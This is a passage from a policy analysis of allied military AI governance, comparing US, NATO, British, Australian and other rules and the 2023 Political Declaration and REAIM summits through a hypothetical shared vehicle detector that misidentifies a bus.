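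The presidential memorandum of June 2026 moved US policy some way back toward the alliance's. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), its aims include fielding systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. These aims are close to NATO's principles on reliability, governability and accountability. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious stance. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the memorandum also seeks more technical staff. They could replace some of the expertise that the testing office lost.

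The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that Europeans had assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would stay within the allies' shared principles, and that Washington has since abandoned many of the concerns behind those principles. The January strategy supports that view better than the June memorandum does. In either case, a European buyer can no longer assume that an American tool has passed the checks in the 2020 policy, and has to ask for the test results.

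NATO promises in its strategy to minimise bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity. If a company adjusts a language model for that purpose, an American official might call the adjustment ideological tuning, so the company could struggle to sell the same model to both NATO and the United States. This conflict is unlikely to matter for a detector that confuses buses with trucks.

The other conflict is over who can shut a model down. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling models without government approval. NATO's governability principle requires that people be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but does not specify who. If State A's supplier found a dangerous fault in a model that C was also using, the supplier might have to wait for A's approval to shut it down while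 C's crews kept using it.

### Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Britain's 2022 policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible* set out five ethical principles covering human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936, turned them into instructions for the armed forces and requires "appropriate human oversight". Each part of the defence ministry now has an officer responsible for applying them, and in 2025 the ministry reported on its progress.

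The Australian rules go into more detail about who is accountable for an AI tool. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires every AI capability to have an "Accountable Officer", who must be an identifiable defence official. A different official may take over when, for example, the capability moves from purchase into service, but the first officer must document the tool's risks and limitations and communicate them to the next before the handover. Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

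This rule works well when a flaw is already known. If one Australian officer had supervised the vehicle detector's tests and another was about to put it into service, the first would have had to pass on the finding about buses. The policy has no equivalent rule for a tool supplied by an ally. An Australian officer would still have to document and accept the limitations of a partner's model, and could reasonably refuse to do so without the partner's test results. But the foreign official who holds those results has no obligations under Australian policy.

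As a NATO member, Canada shares the alliance's six principles, and its 2024 defence AI strategy makes ethics, safety and trust one of its lines of work. New Zealand is not in NATO. A 2025 framework sets general AI principles for its public service, based on those of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, but they were clearly meant more for civilian offices than for military targeting staff. The New Zealand Defence Force may have more specific internal rules.

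| Country | Main rules | Agreement with NATO's principles | Conflict or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2020 principles; January 2026 strategy; June 2026 memorandum | Accountability, reliability, human control | Officials can waive checks that no statute requires; possible clash over bias |
| Britain | 2022 principles; 2024 directive | Close on nearly all points | No separate principle on switching systems off |
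| Australia | March 2026 policy | Close on nearly all points, though outside NATO | No handover rule for partners' tools |
| Canada | NATO's principles; 2024 strategy | All six, as a member | Strategy sets general aims more than targeting rules |
| New Zealand | 2025 public service framework | Accountability, transparency and safety | General principles, written for civilian use |

The Cove calls the American, British and NATO formulas on human judgement "siblings". Each includes the word "appropriate", and none specifies how long an officer must look at a target. Allies can easily accept them together, because a two-second approval breaches none of them on its face.

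### AUKUS and Five Eyes

*Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) found that the role of Five Eyes in this field was relevant but less clearly defined than NATO's. A Five Eyes research group had listed the attributes of trustworthy cyber systems. In April 2024 the five countries' cyber security agencies went further and published joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. That guidance helps State A protect its model's weights from theft, but it does not cover what A should tell C about the model's mistakes.

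AUKUS and Five Eyes do not appear to have public principles comparable to NATO's. The three AUKUS governments share much of their vocabulary on responsible AI, and their project agreements may contain detailed safety terms. But no public document sets a common limit on errors, requires partners to disclose known flaws to each other, or specifies who accepts a model that all three states trained.

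Responsible AI rules can also differ within a single government. Australia's policy covers the armed forces, the defence department's own intelligence organisations and the agency that manages the AUKUS submarines. It does not cover the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency in Five Eyes, which applies a separate ethical framework. An Australian targeting officer and a signals analyst could therefore use the same shared tool under different rules.

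### The principles and the bus

Suppose A, B and C are all NATO members and each has tried to follow the principles. A names the engineer who led the model's development as the responsible person, B names the officer who released its images, and C names the commander. After the strike on the bus, every government can point to a responsible human, as NATO requires, but the principle does not rank the three people or divide responsibility among them. The law already attributes the strike to C, so this matters more for the flaw that A's engineers knew about. The requirement of "clear human responsibility" does not make anyone responsible for telling the other allies about it.

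The traceability principle has a similar weakness. It allows checks at NATO level, national level or both, so A may expect C to test the model on C's road while C assumes A has tested it thoroughly.

The reliability principle is more useful because it requires a well-defined use case. A's model flags 95% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. If the partners agreed to accept no more than one wrong flag in ten, the model would be suitable only for roads with at most about two civilian vehicles for every military one. On a road with 200 civilian and 100 military vehicles, for example, it would flag about 10 civilian vehicles and 95 military ones. C's road has 19 civilian vehicles for every military one. If the use case had been written in those terms, C's officers could have seen before the operation that the road was far outside it. The same operation would have been permitted under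 a use case that read only "detection of military vehicles in aerial video".

Applying the bias mitigation principle could also have revealed the problem, since a detector that mistakes buses for army trucks is biased in the statistical sense. But the strategy's further explanation of the principle concerns bias against individual traits, so a project manager completing a self-assessment might consider gender and ethnicity, find neither relevant to vehicles, and look no further.

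Defenders of common principles can fairly reply that the principles are mainly meant to help allies work together, and that dividing blame is a job for the law. Stanley-Lockman argues that agreement on ethics eases cooperation on doctrine, legal frameworks and technical measures. Without that agreement, an ally with stricter standards might contribute fewer systems, and its partners might conclude that it was leaving them more of the risk to life. Shared principles also help with purchasing. A company could give British and Australian reviewers the same file, containing the use case, the error rates for each type of vehicle, and instructions for switching the tool off. Smaller allies would also find it easier to ask for evidence that larger ones already required.

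This is a real benefit that could indirectly affect responsibility. If the file included a separate error rate for buses, C would learn of the flaw before the operation and could no longer argue that its mistake was reasonable because nobody had told it. If both states had agreed that the file should contain that rate and A left it out, the omission would be easier to prove than a general failure to warn C.

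The Cove essay proposes two further procedures for using the information in operations. First, staff would flag a recommendation if the model's training data came from a partner or its origin is unknown, or if the model was recently updated. The flag would not stop the strike, but it would require fuller records and a review afterwards. Second, after each strike that AI recommended, the unit would record the model, its confidence score, the checks made and any flags, and its headquarters would look for patterns across units.

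Allies could also apply Australia's handover rule between themselves by writing it into their project agreements. An official from A would sign a list of the model's known limitations, an official from C would sign to accept them, and both states would keep a copy. The signatures would show an investigator whether A had disclosed that the model confused buses and covered trucks, and whether C had sent it to that road anyway. They would not transfer A's responsibility to C.

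## The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

On 16 February 2023, the United States presented a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague that the Netherlands organised with South Korea. It wanted to spread principles like NATO's well beyond the alliance. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the declaration's content to the Pentagon's 2020 principles and to NATO's. More than eight months after the summit, the United States had not announced an endorsement by any other state.

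Meanwhile, American diplomats negotiated new wording with other governments. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. About two weeks later the total was 47, according to Vergun's Pentagon news article *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

### What the negotiators dropped

The February version, set out in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, had twelve guidelines. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures. Many of the changes concern single words, but a few removed substantive content.

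The best-known line cut from the declaration committed states to keeping humans in control of every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many of the new endorsers feared that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate. The cut changed little for Britain, France and the United States, which had already made the same commitment in a joint statement, and it does not affect a vehicle detector.

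Two less noticed cuts matter more to allies who build targeting tools together. The February version said the care that personnel take should include "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from the American directive on autonomous weapons. The negotiators removed "human judgment" but kept "appropriate". According to iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Human Rights Watch had challenged the United States to define "appropriate".

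The February text also provided for talks on how to apply the guidelines to exports of military AI. That was its only passage about one state giving a tool to another, and the final text has no equivalent.

### The measures and a jointly built tool

The ten measures cover "military AI capabilities". *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) interprets the phrase broadly to include decision-support systems, intelligence processing and even payroll software. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration. State A's vehicle detector therefore falls within the Declaration, even if A follows the American practice of reviewing only weapons.

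Under the Declaration's measure on legal compliance, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use their AI in line with their own obligations. Reviews are only an example, and Steene and Jenks mention training and the reporting of violations as alternatives. State A could satisfy this measure by checking that its own forces can use the detector lawfully. Its lawyers would not have to ask which road C plans to watch or how long C's crews look at each box.

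Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI that has "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks offer the American directive as a model. It requires senior reviews of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In a joint project, different countries may be responsible for those two stages. A general in A could approve the detector's development, and a general in C its deployment, without either seeing the other's file. B's officials might not regard a batch of labelled images as a high-consequence application.

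The measure on auditing would help C most, but its wording is narrow. States should ensure that "their relevant defense personnel" can audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind their AI. According to Steene and Jenks, the drafters did not mean to give anyone outside a state's own defence establishment access to this material. A's auditors may therefore inspect A's records, but C has no claim to see them. Once C adopts the model, however, it is one of C's capabilities too, and C's own personnel should then be able to audit how it was made. If A refuses to open its records, C must either give up the model or fail to meet its commitment under the Declaration.

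Training raises the same problem. Under the Declaration, people who use AI or approve its use should understand its limits well enough to make sound judgments and resist automation bias, which the February text did not mention. C can teach its crews to be wary of the yellow boxes in general, but it needs A's testers to help write the course if crews are to learn that this model confuses buses with covered trucks.

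States should also define each system's uses and test it within those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check, for example by monitoring, that "critical safety features" have not degraded. This already matters to AUKUS partners, who have retrained models in flight. Suppose retraining on B's feed doubles the share of civilian vehicles that the model wrongly flags, from 5% to 10%. On C's road, with 100 military and 1,900 civilian vehicles, wrong flags would rise from about half of all flags to about two-thirds. If C's analysts checked 30 flags a day, they would expect about 15 errors before the change and 20 after it. A single day with 20 errors could easily happen by chance, so C would need several days of results to be confident that the model had got worse. A might spot the change much sooner by running its standard tests on the new version, but the Declaration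 does not specify whether A, B or C should do the monitoring.

The February version of the Declaration called on states to design their military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate it. The final version calls for "appropriate safeguards" and gives deactivation as one example. For a shared detector, an off switch is useful only if the person who can reach it knows that something is wrong. Partner C's operators have the switch, but partner A's engineers may be the first to find the fault. Since C would not want A to be able to turn the detector off remotely, the partners could require A to warn C at once and let C decide when to stop using it.

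None of the Declaration's ten measures allocates responsibility among states that share a system. Its introduction calls for accountability through "a responsible human chain of command and control". This fits one country's forces, but State A's engineers and State C's commander belong to different chains, and no officer has authority over both.

### Endorsements and the American retreat

By late March 2024 the Declaration had 54 endorsers, including the United States. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea had joined by mid-November 2023. Endorsers therefore included all three AUKUS governments and at least four of the Five Eyes countries. Norway had still not endorsed it in March 2024. Depp worried that countries outside the Declaration might refuse to combine their forces with autonomous systems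 they considered unsafe, and named Norway and the Philippines as the first countries to persuade.

That month 46 endorsers and 14 observers met near Washington. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes the three working groups they set up. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and care by personnel. Austria led the group on oversight, which included legal reviews and bias. As American officials described them, none of these topics included dividing responsibility between partners, although it would have fit naturally under accountability.

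The full group was due to meet again in 2025, but the process stopped after the change of administration in Washington that year, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but it has stopped running the meetings. The Declaration has no secretariat or other body to keep it going.

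American policy since then points away from new common texts. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report commissioned by a United Nations research institute, cites the AI Action Plan, in which the administration complains that "too many" international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation. But a senior State Department official said in June that talks with allies on some issues were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Allies who want American commitments on a shared tool will probably have to get them project by project.

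### Three summits

The Hague meeting was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document separate from the Declaration.

| Summit | Document | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
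| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close; 40 by 26 February; 45 on a later official list | No | No |

Fewer than half of the roughly 85 delegations that Spain's Ministry of Defence (2026) counted at A Coruña signed at first. Several delegates blamed uncertainty over relations between the United States and Europe, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

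The endorsers listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) include Australia, Britain and Canada but not New Zealand. The list has 24 of NATO's 32 members but omits Poland, the three Baltic states and the United States. Norway and the Philippines, the two countries Depp most wanted to join the American declaration, endorsed the Spanish one.

The Reuters report that China stayed out of both earlier documents needs some correction. The American Society of International Law note lists every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia as backing the 2023 text, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singaporean research school, also lists China as an endorser.

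China declined the Seoul text, which contained the line on human control of nuclear weapons that had been dropped from the Declaration (Fortune, 2024). Just Security attributes China's refusal mainly to that line. Yet two months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. If the nuclear line was the obstacle in Seoul, China probably objected more to accepting it in that forum than to the idea. Grantland and colleagues describe the two leaders as agreeing on autonomous weapons, but the leaders' statement covered only nuclear weapons.

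China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". In its account of A Coruña, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays, the ministry supports a leading role for the United Nations but does not explain why China declined to sign. The explanations that have circulated, such as a fear of Western technological dominance, come from a Beijing Daily reporter.

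For co-developers, the REAIM A Coruña document is somewhat more useful than the Declaration. It recommends audit trails, incident reporting and digital forensics, and encourages states to share their methods of legal review where national security allows. It also invites states to remain accountable for "both actions and omissions" throughout a system's life and to avoid "accountability gaps". State A's silence about the buses is such an omission. But the document ties accountability to each state's "respective obligations under international law", so a claimant would still have to show that A had a duty to speak.

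Among the AUKUS governments, Britain and Australia have now endorsed these recommendations and the United States has declined. Britain and Australia could still put audit trails into a shared tool, since American companies and engineers are free to build them.

### The United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly, which adopted non-binding resolutions on it in 2024 and 2025. The second provided for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026, with no power to adopt rules. The United States supported the first but voted against the second, warning of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology and American forces.

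The separate talks on lethal autonomous weapons have not led to treaty negotiations, which Russia blocked at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A treaty might not have covered the bus case anyway, because State A's detector is a decision-support system and probably outside those talks. The General Assembly's broader discussions do cover such systems but are at a much earlier stage.

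### Do the texts constrain anyone?

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the Declaration "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. She thought its common-sense measures could offer a practical route to binding agreement. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards. At the 2024 meeting, allies showed interest in the Pentagon's toolkit for checking AI projects, which they could use without waiting for a treaty.

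The Declaration could also influence how courts judge whether a state took enough care. On the broad reading of Common Article 1, A must make a reasonable effort to stop its partners' violations, and a judge would need some measure of what is reasonable. If A has publicly agreed that states should test AI throughout its life, it will struggle to argue that testing each update was too much to expect.

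That argument helps only where a duty already exists. Customary law requires states to act from a sense of legal obligation, and the Declaration's drafters stress that it creates no new legal obligations. The Declaration can also work against the victim. A could cite the auditing measure as evidence that careful governments open their records only to their own personnel, and that withholding the test results from C was therefore normal practice.

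Campaigners for a treaty see the Declaration as a way to avoid one. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), was less critical but also considered the text inadequate to the risks.

The evidence that the Declaration has displaced law is weak. France and Germany endorsed it and still joined the 2025 call for treaty negotiations. Britain, Australia and the United States did not join that call, but the US government had opposed a binding treaty for years before 2023. Russia, which blocked the negotiations, never endorsed the Declaration.

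The criticism that the Declaration constrains nobody is much stronger. Six of its ten measures depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but they have no deadline and nobody collects the information. Hegseth cut back the Pentagon's testing office eighteen months after the United States had agreed to rigorous testing. The other endorsers had no procedure for objecting, and the meetings where they might have raised the issue had stopped. Treaties can fail too, but the states that recently left the mine ban treaty had to give formal notice and wait, whereas a government can abandon the Declaration without telling anyone.

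In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to take over, with the REAIM summits doing some of the practical work that the Declaration's members used to do. That would let states keep exchanging methods, though without the country that supplies much of the technology.

Partners in a joint project could more quickly copy the measures into their own binding agreement and change any wording that applies only within each state. In the auditing measure, they could replace "their relevant defense personnel" with "the partners' relevant defence personnel". C's reviewers would then have a right to A's test results, including those on buses.
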